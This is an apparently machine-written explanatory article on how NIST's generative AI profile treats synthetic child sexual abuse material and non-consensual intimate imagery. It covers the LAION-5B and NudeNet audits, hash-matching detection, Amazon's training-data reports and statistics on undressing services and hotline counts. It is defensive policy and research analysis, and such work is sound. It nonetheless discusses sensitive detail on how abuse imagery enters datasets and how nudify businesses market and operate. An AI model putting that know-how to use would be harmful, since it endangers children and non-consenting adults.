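# Obscene, Degrading and Abusive Content in NIST AI 600-1, Including Synthetic CSAM and NCII

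## What the NIST profile says about abusive sexual imagery and what it asks for

Image generators can make photorealistic pictures of people, including real people, and some people use them to make sexual images of children or of adults who never consented. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST AI 600-1), published in 2024 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists this misuse among twelve risks of generative AI, under the name "Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content". The profile describes each risk in a page or less and then suggests steps that organizations can take against it.

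### Origin and standing

The profile applies NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), published in January 2023, to generative AI. The framework divides risk management into four functions: Govern (setting policies and responsibilities), Map (working out how people will use a system and what could go wrong), Measure (testing and monitoring) and Manage (acting on the results). NIST is not a regulator and both documents are voluntary, so ignoring the profile does not itself break any federal rule. Texas has since given the profile some indirect legal weight. Its AI law, in force since January 2026, offers a defense to companies that find a violation through internal review while following the profile or a similar framework.

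President Biden ordered the profile in Executive Order 14110, which he signed on October 30, 2023. NIST took advice from a Generative AI Public Working Group, which was open to anyone and covered only governance, content provenance (recording where a piece of content came from and how it changed), pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure. NIST released a draft in April 2024. In May, it used a notice in the Federal Register (2024) to request comments on that draft and three others under the same order, including NIST AI 100-4, a report on techniques for dealing with synthetic content.

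The law firm Hogan Lovells counted twelve risks and more than 400 possible actions in the draft in *Mitigating Generative AI Risks*. NIST cut the actions by about half, to 212 in the final tables, but kept the risk of obscene, degrading and abusive content intact. The accounting firm KPMG listed that risk under the same name in a summary of the draft, whereas the neighboring category "Toxicity, bias, and homogenization" had a new title by July.

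President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, which ended the instruction but did not withdraw the publication. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to revise the AI RMF by removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, but did not mention sexual imagery among them. RiskTemplate's *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, describes the revision as removing certain language and leaving the four functions unchanged. In June 2026 NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page carried a notice that version 1.0 "is being revised" and still listed the profile.

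NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last changed on September 30, 2026, now uses that phrase for artificial intelligence, although it links to the framework under the old name. In a bulletin of November 9, NIST (2026) announced a draft on attacks against machine learning systems in a new "Super Intelligence" series, with the same title as an earlier report in the AI series. NIST might also reissue the profile in the new series, but it has announced no successor on any of these pages, and the July 2024 text is still the version to use in December 2026.

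### Terms and the law behind them

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is imagery of the sexual abuse or exploitation of anyone under 18. Federal statutes still call it "child pornography". Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is nude or sexual imagery of a person made or shared without that person's consent. NIST uses the term only for imagery of adults. Either kind is "synthetic" when it is made or altered with AI.

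A perceptual hash is a short fingerprint of an image that changes only a little when someone resizes, crops or recompresses the picture, whereas a cryptographic hash changes completely if one pixel changes. A program can therefore compare an image's perceptual hash with those of images that analysts have already identified and report any match within a set distance, without anyone having to look at the image. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed in 2009, is the best-known system. The method finds copies of known images, so it can't detect a picture that a model has just generated.

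Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly possess CSAM, with no general exception for researchers or for companies testing their products. A narrow defense covers a person who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police. The law does not require online service providers to search for CSAM, but once they have actual knowledge of apparent CSAM on their service, they must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) through its CyberTipline and preserve the reported material for a year.

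The law on synthetic images of children is more complicated. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on images that appear to show minors but involve no real child. Congress responded in 2003, and the current definition of child pornography covers computer-generated images "indistinguishable from" those of a real minor, as well as images altered so that an identifiable child appears in them. A separate statute bans obscene depictions of minors whether or not the child exists. How far that statute applies to material kept at home is in dispute. In February 2025, a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of privately possessing obscene AI-generated images, citing a 1969 precedent that protects private possession of obscenity, and the government appealed.

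The main federal law covering intimate images of adults, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, is newer than the profile. The act makes it a crime to publish or threaten to publish such images of an identifiable adult without consent, including "digital forgeries", but it does not criminalize making them. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

### The claims in section 2.11

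Section 2.11 of the NIST profile describes the risk in three paragraphs and cites sources through web links in the text. The order of the links roughly indicates which source supports each claim.

The section opens with the general claim that generative AI can make it easier to produce and access "illegal" NCII and CSAM, and that such content can cause privacy, psychological, emotional and even physical harm. It cites no source on sexual imagery for this sentence. The word "illegal" also overstated the legal protection for adults depicted in synthetic NCII in July 2024, when they depended mostly on a patchwork of state laws.

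NIST next discusses deepfakes, meaning realistic synthetic media, of real individuals, "including children". It also argues that even when generated images resemble nobody, their prevalence can divert time and resources from finding real victims. An investigator who cannot tell whether a child in a picture exists has to assume that the child does. The passage links to Atherton's 2024 survey of deepfake and child safety incidents, published by the AI Incident Database. A collection of incidents can establish that something happens, but it is weak evidence of how much of investigators' time it takes. The argument still matters because it identifies a harm from images that depict no real child. The government made a related argument in *Ashcroft*, that virtual images make it harder to prosecute people who abuse real children, and the Court rejected it as a ground for the ban.

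For adults, NIST says that NCII "disproportionately impacts women and sexual minorities" and can lead to worse mental health, substance abuse and suicidal thoughts. It links to a 2023 Brookings commentary by West on AI's risks to women and to two academic studies, by Karasavva and colleagues (2021) and Said and colleagues (2022). Both studies concern the non-consensual sharing of intimate images in general, so NIST is inferring, reasonably, that findings about NCII as a whole also apply to synthetic NCII.

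The third paragraph covers models and markets, starting with training data, which may unintentionally include CSAM and NCII. NIST cites a report that found hundreds of known CSAM images in "several commonly used" datasets. The link leads to Thiel's 2023 Stanford investigation of LAION-5B, a public index of more than five billion image links and captions.

The profile then states, without linking to a source, that even models trained on "clean" data can produce synthetic NCII and CSAM. This may be the most consequential claim in the section. It seems plausible because image models combine concepts that never appeared together in training. If it is true, cleaning a dataset removes illegal files and the repeated harm to the children in them, but not the model's ability to produce new ones. Developers would then also need to control the finished model's output.

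Finally, NIST writes that websites, apps and custom models for making synthetic NCII have moved from niche forums to "mainstream, automated, and scaled online businesses". NIST cites a 2023 report by Lakatos at Graphika, a social network analysis company, on undressing services, which use AI to make a photographed person appear nude. The profile is voluntary, and a business whose product is NCII has no reason to adopt its suggestions, so the profile can affect such a business only indirectly, through the developers and hosts whose models it uses.

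### The fourteen suggested actions

Each action in the profile has a number and one or more tags naming the risks it addresses. Fourteen of the 212 actions have the tag for abusive content.

| Function | Action | What NIST suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | GV-1.3-001 | Weigh obscene or offensive output, psychological impacts and possible malicious use, among other factors, when setting risk tiers |
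| Govern | GV-1.3-004 | Ask stakeholder communities which uses are unacceptable |
| Govern | GV-1.4-001 | Set up policies and mechanisms to prevent the generation of CSAM, NCII or unlawful content |
| Govern | GV-1.4-002 | Adopt transparent acceptable use policies that address illegal uses |
| Govern | GV-4.2-001 | Write terms of use and terms of service |
| Map | MP-1.1-004 | Document foreseeable illegal uses that exceed the organization's risk tolerance |
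| Map | MP-4.1-004 | Document policies for curating training data |
| Map | MP-5.1-002 | Identify and rank harms linked to content provenance, such as deepfakes and NCII, and judge how well provenance tools address them |
| Measure | MS-1.1-005 | Evaluate new methods for measuring risks without degrading the model's accuracy |
| Measure | MS-2.6-001 | Assess harm to the health of workers exposed to sexually explicit, offensive or violent material |
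| Measure | MS-2.6-002 | Assess training data for obscenity, among other problems |
| Manage | MG-2.2-001 | Compare outputs with guidelines and risk tolerances set in advance |
| Manage | MG-2.2-005 | Analyze output for harmful content, including NCII |
| Manage | MG-3.2-005 | Install filters against illegal or harmful content, including CSAM and NCII |

Only GV-1.4-001 and MG-3.2-005 name CSAM. Two more, MP-5.1-002 and MG-2.2-005, name NCII. The other ten actions tagged with this risk are general good practice. MS-1.1-005 is the oddest of them because its examples are content provenance, offensive cyber capabilities and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, and nothing in its wording concerns sexual imagery. MS-2.6-001 is more specific to this risk than it looks, since the people who label data and review outputs may see this material for hours a day.

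Suppose a small company fine-tunes an openly available image model on stock photographs and puts it on a website where customers type prompts or upload pictures to edit. Under the Govern function, its managers would place the product in a high risk tier because it accepts photographs of real people (GV-1.3-001). They would consult a victims' organization, for example, about which uses to forbid (GV-1.3-004), and write those bans into the acceptable use policy and the terms of service (GV-1.4-002, GV-4.2-001). They would also make someone responsible for preventing CSAM and NCII (GV-1.4-001).

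Under the Map actions, the team would write down the obvious abuses, such as a customer uploading a classmate's photograph to have it undressed (MP-1.1-004). The team would also record how it chose its stock photographs (MP-4.1-004) and ask whether a watermark helps with NCII (MP-5.1-002). A watermark helps only partly, because labeling an image as fake does little for the person whose face is in it.

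Under Measure, the company would check the fine-tuning data for obscene material (MS-2.6-002), assess whether new measurement methods suit its product (MS-1.1-005) and find out how the work affects its moderators (MS-2.6-001). The original model's training data is harder to check, since the company may not have access to it. Under Manage, the company would filter prompts, uploads and outputs (MG-3.2-005), review output for NCII (MG-2.2-005) and compare the results with its own rules (MG-2.2-001).

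None of the fourteen actions covers what a company should do if, after launch, a filter stops an upload and the moderator who opens it believes it is CSAM. A company with only these actions to go by might delete the file, ban the customer and consider the matter closed. If it counts as a provider under the reporting statute, as a company hosting customers' uploads probably does, it would have failed to make a mandatory report and destroyed material it should have preserved.

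### What the actions leave out

No action in the profile mentions NCMEC. The closest is MG-4.3-003, which covers legally required incident reporting, but its examples are health data breaches and autonomous vehicle crashes, and it is tagged only for information security and data privacy. The actions also don't mention matching hashes against lists of known CSAM, which a company could do with both training images and customer uploads. MS-2.7-005 does mention "digital fingerprints", but as a way of authenticating content.

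The NIST profile is less explicit about removing CSAM from training data than about removing CBRN information or intellectual property. MG-3.1-004 suggests that organizations make a reasonable effort to find the latter two in their training data and delete them where appropriate. It does not mention CSAM, although NIST reports in section 2.11 that such images have turned up in training datasets. The actions tagged for abusive content ask an organization to assess its data and document its curation policies. Read literally, they would let a developer find obscene material, record it and leave it in place. No sensible developer would read them that way for CSAM, since possessing it is a crime.

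The profile also does not specifically suggest testing for abusive content. Several of its suggested actions involve red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model produce forbidden output to find weaknesses in its safeguards. These actions are tagged for CBRN, bias, information security and other risks, but not abusive content. Nor is MS-2.6-007, which suggests checking regularly whether users can get around safety measures. Yet in its section on violent and hateful content, NIST warns that restrictions on output can fail against unfamiliar prompts, and names abusive content as one of the risks this applies to. The law may explain part of the omission, since a tester who produces CSAM may commit a crime. It does not explain why the profile does not suggest testing safeguards by lawful means, or testing for NCII with consenting adults.

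The actions are also spread unevenly across risks. Thirty-one carry the CBRN tag, more than twice as many as carry the tag for abusive content, although NIST cites studies in which language models gave "minimal assistance" with biological threats beyond ordinary web searches. Severity could justify the difference, because a biological attack might kill a great many people. But NIST writes that it chose its risks based on the existing evidence for them, and by July 2024 there was direct evidence of people using generative AI to make abusive images.

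NIST responds to much of this in the profile's introduction. The suggested actions "primarily address" the working group's four themes, and the agency planned to add subcategories, risks and actions in later revisions. The introduction also tells organizations that the AI RMF and its companion Playbook already apply to generative AI, and under GV-1.1-001, they should follow applicable laws, which would include the duty to report. Executive Order 14110 also assigned the survey of techniques for preventing synthetic CSAM and NCII to a separate report, which became AI 100-4. NIST's *Develop a report on authenticating, labeling, or detecting synthetic content* records that the same working group supported that assignment.

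The reply is more convincing for hash matching, which AI 100-4 could cover, than for red-teaming or reports to NCMEC. Red-teaming is pre-deployment testing, and a report to NCMEC is a clear example of incident disclosure. In the appendix on incident disclosure, NIST writes that "formal channels do not currently exist to report and document AI incidents". That was broadly true of AI incidents in general, but the CyberTipline had been open for reports of CSAM since 1998. The division of labor between the two documents is also easy to miss, because the profile's only pointer to AI 100-4 is in a footnote about deepfakes in the section on information integrity, not in section 2.11.

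## Training data audits of LAION-5B and later datasets

NIST bases its claim that CSAM has entered AI training data on an investigation of LAION-5B, described in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023). David Thiel was then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied harms from online technology.

LAION, a German nonprofit, built the index from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and discarded images that did not seem to match their captions. Developers who want to train a model on the dataset have to download the images from the original websites. LAION therefore distributed links to abuse images, and developers who followed all the links acquired the images.

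### How Thiel searched the dataset

The study began with a tip from Alex Champandard, an AI researcher who had found an entry whose caption seemed to describe child exploitation, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). Thiel checked a sample of suspect entries with PhotoDNA and got no matches. US law gave people in the field good reason not to look for such images, but Thiel continued because they had only anecdotes and nobody had measured the problem, as he explained in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, an interview by Hendrix (2023).

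Thiel started in September 2023. He could not check the whole dataset because Microsoft's PhotoDNA service accepted about five queries a second by default, and at that rate a full check would have taken about 37 years. He instead sampled the entries most likely to be illegal, judging by their captions and the explicit-content scores from LAION's own classifier.

Thiel's team at Stanford sent only the web address of each entry in a sample to Microsoft's PhotoDNA service, which fetched the image and reported any match with known CSAM. The team never viewed or stored the images. It passed the matching addresses to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), a charity that runs Canada's hotline for online child exploitation and can lawfully view such material. C3P's analysts confirmed or rejected each match they could check and noted cases where they could not judge the person's age.

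Thiel's team then used the confirmed matches to find more. Software can represent an image as an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for images with similar content. The team looked up the entries whose embeddings were closest to each confirmed match (a nearest-neighbor query) and sent those addresses to PhotoDNA as well. C3P's check mattered because a false match would have misdirected the next search. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* gives figures for the first round. One segment of the dataset yielded 27 matches, and the queries around them produced 2,773 candidates, of which 1,954 were still online. PhotoDNA matched 88 of those, but only 43 were distinct images, and some appeared up to eight times.

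To look for images that analysts had not yet cataloged, the team ran a classifier from Thorn, a child safety nonprofit, on images that PhotoDNA had not matched. It sent the addresses of the highest-scoring images to C3P. The team also compared cryptographic hashes in LAION's metadata with NCMEC's list of known CSAM, which works even when an image is no longer online.

### Reconciling the counts

404 Media reported 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, of which outside parties had validated 1,008. Both figures are accurate, but other outlets mostly gave only one. *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023) cites more than 3,200 suspected images, while *A widely used AI image training database contained explicit pictures of children* (Jones, 2023) cites more than 1,000 illegal ones.

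Many of the unconfirmed two thirds of suspected images had probably gone offline before anyone could check them, so they were not necessarily false alarms. LAION later described the 1,008 as links that were still live in December 2023, and Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that C3P confirmed matches "where possible". An unconfirmed match with NCMEC's list is still strong evidence, since NCMEC's analysts review an image at least three times before adding its hash.

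David (2023), in *Researchers uncover child abuse imagery in popular AI training dataset*, reported "at least 1,679" illegal images, and heise online's *RE-LAION-5B* cited 1,673 references to them. These two figures are harder to explain, but may be subtotals or come from different versions of the report. Stanford's record for Thiel's study lists revisions on four days in December 2023 and on April 23, 2024. NIST's word "hundreds" matches the abstract and is conservative compared with any of these totals.

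LAION-5B has about 5.8 billion entries, so the 3,226 suspected images are roughly one in 1.8 million and the 1,008 validated images are one in 5.8 million. Both rates are almost certainly too low, because Thiel searched only part of the dataset, the hash lists were incomplete and about 30% of the links he checked were dead. If the dead links had led to CSAM as often as the live ones, the total would be about 43% higher. Thiel told Hendrix that his "gut feeling" was two to five times what he had found, or about 6,500 to 16,000 images. That would be between one in 900,000 and one in 360,000 entries.

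Thiel also said that a lot of NCII shows up in the dataset, which makes NIST's statement that training data may include NCII plausible. He did not count it. NCII of adults would be much harder to count than CSAM, because a picture does not show whether the person in it consented.

### LAION's withdrawal and Re-LAION-5B

LAION (2023) took its datasets offline on December 19, the day before Stanford published the report. It called the step temporary and said it had filtered the datasets for illegal content before releasing them. Thiel accepted that LAION had tried, but he told Hendrix that with a child safety organization's help it could have removed all known CSAM while it was still collecting links. LAION's staff had known about the risk since at least 2021, when the lead engineer wrote in a public chat that there was "no guarantee" they had removed everything.

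LAION complained about learning of the findings from a journalist a day before publication, when Stanford had known of the links for weeks or months. Security researchers normally warn the affected organization first, so that it can fix the problem before the public hears of it. The criticism seems fair, since LAION could have taken the links out of circulation sooner with an earlier warning.

By the end of the study, Thiel doubted that anyone could clean the dataset safely, because a corrected version might reveal which links were illegal. LAION (2024) tried to solve this problem in Re-LAION-5B, released on August 30, 2024. LAION removed tens of millions of other entries along with the illegal links so that the illegal ones would not stand out. The stricter of the two versions also leaves out most sexual content. LAION offers both for research, requires users to register and strongly advises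 against building products on them.

To find the illegal links, LAION compared its stored hashes with lists from C3P, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF, a British hotline) and Thiel. C3P's list matched 1,129 entries, the IWF's 18 and Thiel's 1,714. LAION removed 2,236 links in all, fewer than the sum of the three, presumably because the lists overlapped. LAION called 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on the links to CSAM known to C3P and the IWF, and argued that claims of many thousands were therefore wrong.

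That argument is only partly convincing. LAION had computed its hashes in early 2023, so it could check images that had since disappeared from the web, which Thiel could not do with PhotoDNA. But these were cryptographic hashes, which match only exact copies. Thiel supplied 3,114 hashes, and LAION found 1,714 matching entries. If all of Thiel's hashes came from images in LAION-5B, exact matching missed at least 1,400 of them. LAION also did not look for images that its partners had never seen. Its figure is a good upper bound for exact copies of known images, but Thiel's larger estimate of the total remains possible.

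### One dataset or several

The profile places the images in "several commonly used" training datasets. The Stanford page that NIST links to describes a single open dataset, and Thiel's abstract names only LAION-5B. Jones reported that Stanford scanned no other dataset for the study.

Most readers of the profile would take "several" to mean datasets that different people had collected separately. One could still defend the plural by counting the three parts of LAION-5B, which are for captions in English, captions in other languages and captions whose language LAION could not identify. Thiel's hashes matched 788, 487 and 439 entries in them respectively. Developers also build smaller training sets from LAION-5B, and any of these could contain some of the same links.

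LAION-400M, an older and smaller dataset, offers less support for NIST's wording. Thiel mentions it because Google trained its first Imagen image generator partly on it. In the passage he quotes, Imagen's developers reported finding pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes in the dataset, but not CSAM. LAION also withdrew LAION-400M in December 2023 as a precaution. When NIST published the profile, the study it cited had found CSAM in one dataset, so "a commonly used dataset" would have been more accurate.

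### From the dataset to the model

Thiel's methods search for images in the dataset and do not examine any model. The Stanford Internet Observatory nevertheless wrote in its headline that image models had trained on child abuse. Stability AI, the company most closely associated with Stable Diffusion, disputed the implication, telling 404 Media that it had trained its models on a filtered subset of LAION-5B and then fine-tuned them to reduce remaining problems. It added that a different company, Runway, had released Stable Diffusion 1.5, the version that concerned Thiel most.

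Thiel, by contrast, told Hendrix that developers trained the first Stable Diffusion models on a broad cross-section of the dataset, including the material that LAION's classifier had marked as explicit, where most of the CSAM was. Both accounts could be true if they describe different versions. Stability AI did not specify in its statement what its filter had removed, so the statement does not show whether any particular image was used to train a model.

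Even if a model trained on these images, their effect on its output is uncertain. Before the study, child safety researchers thought models produced CSAM by combining concepts learned from lawful pictures. Thiel wrote that the presence of CSAM does not necessarily mean it "drastically influences" output beyond this ability to combine concepts, though it "likely does still exert influence". He was mainly concerned about repeated images, because a model is more likely to reproduce features of an image that appears many times in its training data. Duplicates could therefore make its output resemble a particular victim.

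Jones's statement that the images help models produce explicit pictures of children is a reasonable guess, but Thiel did not demonstrate it. A direct test would require comparing the output of two models that differ only in whether they were trained with the images, and generating that output might be a crime.

Thiel regarded the models as a bigger problem than the dataset. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, he commended LAION when it released the cleaned version but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models". Runway had removed the older Stable Diffusion model from Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, the day before the release, calling this a planned retirement of research models it no longer maintained. People who had already downloaded the model could keep using it.

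### The NudeNet audit

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) later did its own audit of NudeNet, a dataset of more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and pornography sites that researchers use to train nudity detectors. *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports that C3P used image matching and manual review to find nearly 680 images that it knew or suspected to be abusive or exploitative material of minors. More than 120 of them showed victims whom the authorities had identified or already knew of. C3P did not search for material that was new to it.

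C3P's count amounts to about one image in 1,000 in NudeNet, a far higher rate than in LAION-5B. The comparison is rough because C3P included some harmful images that may not meet the legal definition of CSAM, but a higher rate is to be expected in a dataset collected for nudity. The images had been available for download since June 2019. C3P found more than 250 academic works that cited or used NudeNet or a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it reviewed, 13 had used the dataset and 29 the classifier. The administrators of the download site removed the images after C3P sent them a notice.

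NudeNet is not a training set for image generators, so it does not directly support NIST's reference to more than one dataset. It is more relevant to the profile's advice on filters (MG-3.2-005). A developer who trains a nudity filter on scraped images may acquire CSAM, and would need to check those images as carefully as a generator's training data.

### Amazon's million reports

In 2025, NCMEC's reporting form had a single checkbox for generative AI, which companies ticked for anything from a newly generated image to an old photograph in a training set, as Pfefferkorn explained in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. The *New York Times* therefore made a mistake that July when it reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, 380,000 of them from Amazon, and presented the total as a surge in AI-generated images.

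A Bloomberg investigation, published in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), showed that Amazon had been scanning its training data for matches with known CSAM. Amazon said that none of its CSAM reports concerned AI-generated material and that it had removed the flagged content before training. It identified the data's origin only as external sources, including the public web.

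The reports were of almost no use to investigators. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that they contained "very little to almost no information" about where the images came from or whether they were still online, and called them "inactionable". NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that Amazon had not included the files or their hashes. Amazon responded in a statement to Engadget (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*) that it had warned NCMEC of this in 2024, when it set up a separate channel for these reports to keep them from diluting its other reports.

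Most of Amazon's reports also turned out to be wrong. Amazon had set its matching threshold low to avoid missing anything, and it reported the matches before anyone had reviewed them. In its transparency report for 2025, Amazon wrote that it had flagged 1,098,047 images and videos and that human reviewers later confirmed only 4,376 as CSAM. It retracted the other 99.6%. Thiel avoided this problem by having C3P check matches before he counted them as validated. A company could follow NIST's suggestion to assess its training data (MS-2.6-002) and still repeat Amazon's mistake, because the profile has no advice on confirming matches.

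The confirmed total is still larger than the number C3P validated in LAION-5B. The rate may be similar to LAION-5B's, since Amazon wrote that it had scanned "billions" of items, but the company gave no exact figure. Amazon gave NCMEC the web addresses of the confirmed images, although in January it had said it lacked the data for an actionable report. An address can help NCMEC get an image taken down, even if it does not identify the child or the abuser. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* listed Amazon's AI division among companies whose reports mostly lacked adequate information, but noted significant improvement in early 2026.

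Google and OpenAI also told Bloomberg that their scans of training data had turned up potential CSAM, which they reported. Anthropic said it scans its data but had made no such reports, and Meta, which also scans, did not comment on whether it had found any. It is unclear how much these companies found. An NCMEC official told Bloomberg that companies other than Amazon had together made "a handful of reports", but NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page lists more than 12,000 reports of CSAM in training data for 2025, not counting Amazon's. These findings support NIST's use of the plural better than the study it cited. However, they come from private datasets that outsiders cannot examine, whereas Thiel could audit LAION-5B because LAION had published it.

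## Records of how the imagery spreads and whom it harms

NIST's description of undressing services as a mainstream online business closely follows its source. In *A Revealing Picture*, Lakatos (2023) identified 34 providers whose websites had over 24 million unique visitors in September 2023, and 52 messaging groups with at least a million users in total. Lakatos found that many services offered a few free images before charging, took card payments through mainstream processors and rewarded customers for referrals. He attributed the growth mainly to open-source image models, which let operators make realistic images cheaply and save customers from having to run a model themselves.

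### Traffic to undressing services

Lakatos took his visitor figure from Similarweb, a company that estimates web traffic from partial data. A unique visitor is roughly one device or browser that opens a site during the month, so someone who tried five of the 34 sites would probably count five times. The figure is a rough measure of interest and can't be converted into a number of images or victims, because some visitors never upload a photograph and a paying customer might make hundreds of images.

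Website traffic also misses mobile apps, messaging bots and models that people run on their own computers. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* describes nearly 35,000 downloadable tools, all hosted on a single platform, for making deepfakes of identifiable people. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022.

Lakatos also counted posts on Reddit and X with referral links to the services. He found 1,280 in 2022 and over 32,100 in 2023 up to the time of writing, a rise of 2,408%. Comparing a full year with part of one understates the growth. However, he searched for links to services he had identified in 2023. That list may include services that launched that year, which could not have had links in 2022, and would omit services that had already closed. These two biases probably exaggerate the growth, perhaps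 by a lot.

Many of the accounts posting these links showed signs of automation, so the posts are better evidence of marketing than of demand. Graphika's follow-up report, *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph* (Patane, 2026), describes a more extreme case, in which about 45,000 accounts on X, very likely automated or fake, posted more than 74,000 advertisements for one service between April 2025 and February 2026. Patane examined the ten busiest accounts in one week and found that their posts got little or no engagement.

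The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism and online abuse, reports in *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) that social media accounts for only 3.6% of traffic to the ten largest nudify sites. Direct visits account for 52.4% and unpaid search results for 25%. Some direct visitors may have first seen the site in an advertisement, but search engines seem to matter more than the volume of social media posts would suggest.

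Two other studies provide data from between Graphika's first count and ISD's latest. In an earlier ISD study, *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online*, Puglielli and Craanen (2025) measured traffic to 31 sites. *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025), from Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, covers ten of the largest sites.

| Period | Sites | Estimated monthly traffic | Source |
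|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 34 | Over 24 million unique visitors | Lakatos |
| May 2025 | 31 | Almost 21 million visits | Puglielli and Craanen |
| October 2025 | 10 | Over 10 million visits | Indicator |
| Winter 2025–26 | 181 | Over 40 million unique visitors | ISD |

ISD covered almost six times as many sites as the earlier studies, including face-swapping and image-editing tools that lacked safeguards, so the last row does not show that the audience doubled. The best evidence of growth is that the busiest site in ISD's latest study had 9 million monthly visitors, while the busiest in May 2025 had almost 4 million visits, but these may be different kinds of tool. Indicator's more consistent comparison found that traffic rose 4% in six months. It seems safe to conclude that the services have kept a large audience despite years of enforcement.

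Enforcement has had some effect in app stores. ISD easily found undressing apps in Apple's and Google's stores in March 2026, but the same searches returned none in June.

### Incidents and hotline counts

The profile's source on children is *Deepfakes and Child Safety* (Atherton, 2024), a survey of incidents from 2023. It covers three court cases, in South Korea, Quebec and North Carolina, and incidents in Spain, New Jersey and Washington State in which girls' classmates or neighbors circulated fake nude images of them. In the North Carolina case, a child psychiatrist had altered ordinary photographs of minors, including one from a school dance.

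Atherton relied on court cases and news coverage and did not try to estimate how common such misuse was. Most of the cases involved real children, and only the South Korean case clearly concerned children who did not exist. The survey therefore supports NIST's statement about deepfakes of real children much better than its argument about diverted resources.

The IWF, the British hotline, has published yearly counts since then. Its analysts found 6,310 AI-generated images of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and gender. Some showed children under two (IWF, 2026).

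The growth of AI-generated child sexual abuse material depends heavily on what one counts. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) counts reports containing such material, which rose from 193 in 2024 to 491 in 2025. A single report can contain many images. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* records a rise in the number of videos from 13 to 3,443. The total number of images and videos rose by only 14%, according to Euronews' *Infinite violations* (2026), and reached 8,029, according to IWF's *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026).

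If these figures all use the same definitions, the IWF must have found about 7,000 still images in 2024 and a third fewer in 2025. The IWF suggests that some offenders switched to video as video models became easier to get. The 40% increase in 2026 is therefore measured against a low year, but if the pace holds, the full-year total would still be well above 2024's.

The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* gives 4,586 still images for 2025, more than the 4,512 in the October 2026 comparison. The IWF may have revised its data. By either count, AI-generated images were about 1% of the 449,298 images the IWF classed as child sexual abuse that year.

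The true share is probably higher. IWF analysts label an image as AI-generated if it has obvious mistakes, the victim says it is fake, or the creator has left information about using AI. Image models make fewer obvious mistakes as they improve, so analysts are likely to count more synthetic images as photographs. The totals also depend on where the analysts search and what the public reports to them. Euronews adds that investigators find it increasingly difficult to tell synthetic images from real ones. This supports NIST's argument about diverted resources better than anything in Atherton's survey does, but it doesn't measure the time lost.

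NCMEC's totals are much larger because companies send it reports from all over the world. Radar Digital's *Child exploitation and AI* (2026) says AI-related reports to NCMEC rose from 4,700 in 2023 to more than 400,000 in 2025, which Childlight, a child safety research institute, calculated as an increase of more than 8,400%. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) cautions that these figures count tips, not victims or images, and that many of the tips do not establish what role AI played.

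Childlight's total for 2025 almost certainly leaves out Amazon's reports about training data, because it is lower than the count for the first half of that year that includes them. Even without them, the rise reflects both more abuse and more companies looking for it and marking their reports as AI-related, so it does not show that 85 times as many people were making the material. The AI-related reports were also only about 2% of all the reports NCMEC received in 2025. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) puts that total at 21.3 million.

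### Victims and the evidence of harm

Surveys can reach victims who never contact a hotline. Indicator's *Synthetic non consensual intimate imagery*, a library of research summaries, includes a 2025 Thorn survey in which 6% of Americans aged 13 to 17 said that someone had targeted them with a deepfake nude. Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* reports that one in five young people in a Save the Children survey in Spain said this had happened to them as minors. The surveys covered different countries and age ranges, and both rely on answers that could not be verified.

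Tech Policy Press' *Digital Exploitation* reports that in a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, 15% of US students and 11% of teachers had heard of deepfake NCII of people connected with their school in 2023–24. A whole school may hear about one image, so these percentages are a poor measure of the number of victims.

Few of those affected seem to ask for help. Report Remove, a British service that helps children get sexual images of themselves taken down, received 397 reports in 2025 of images that children believed to be faked or altered, and 420 in 2026 by early October, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026). If even 1% of British teenagers had been targeted, there would be tens of thousands of victims.

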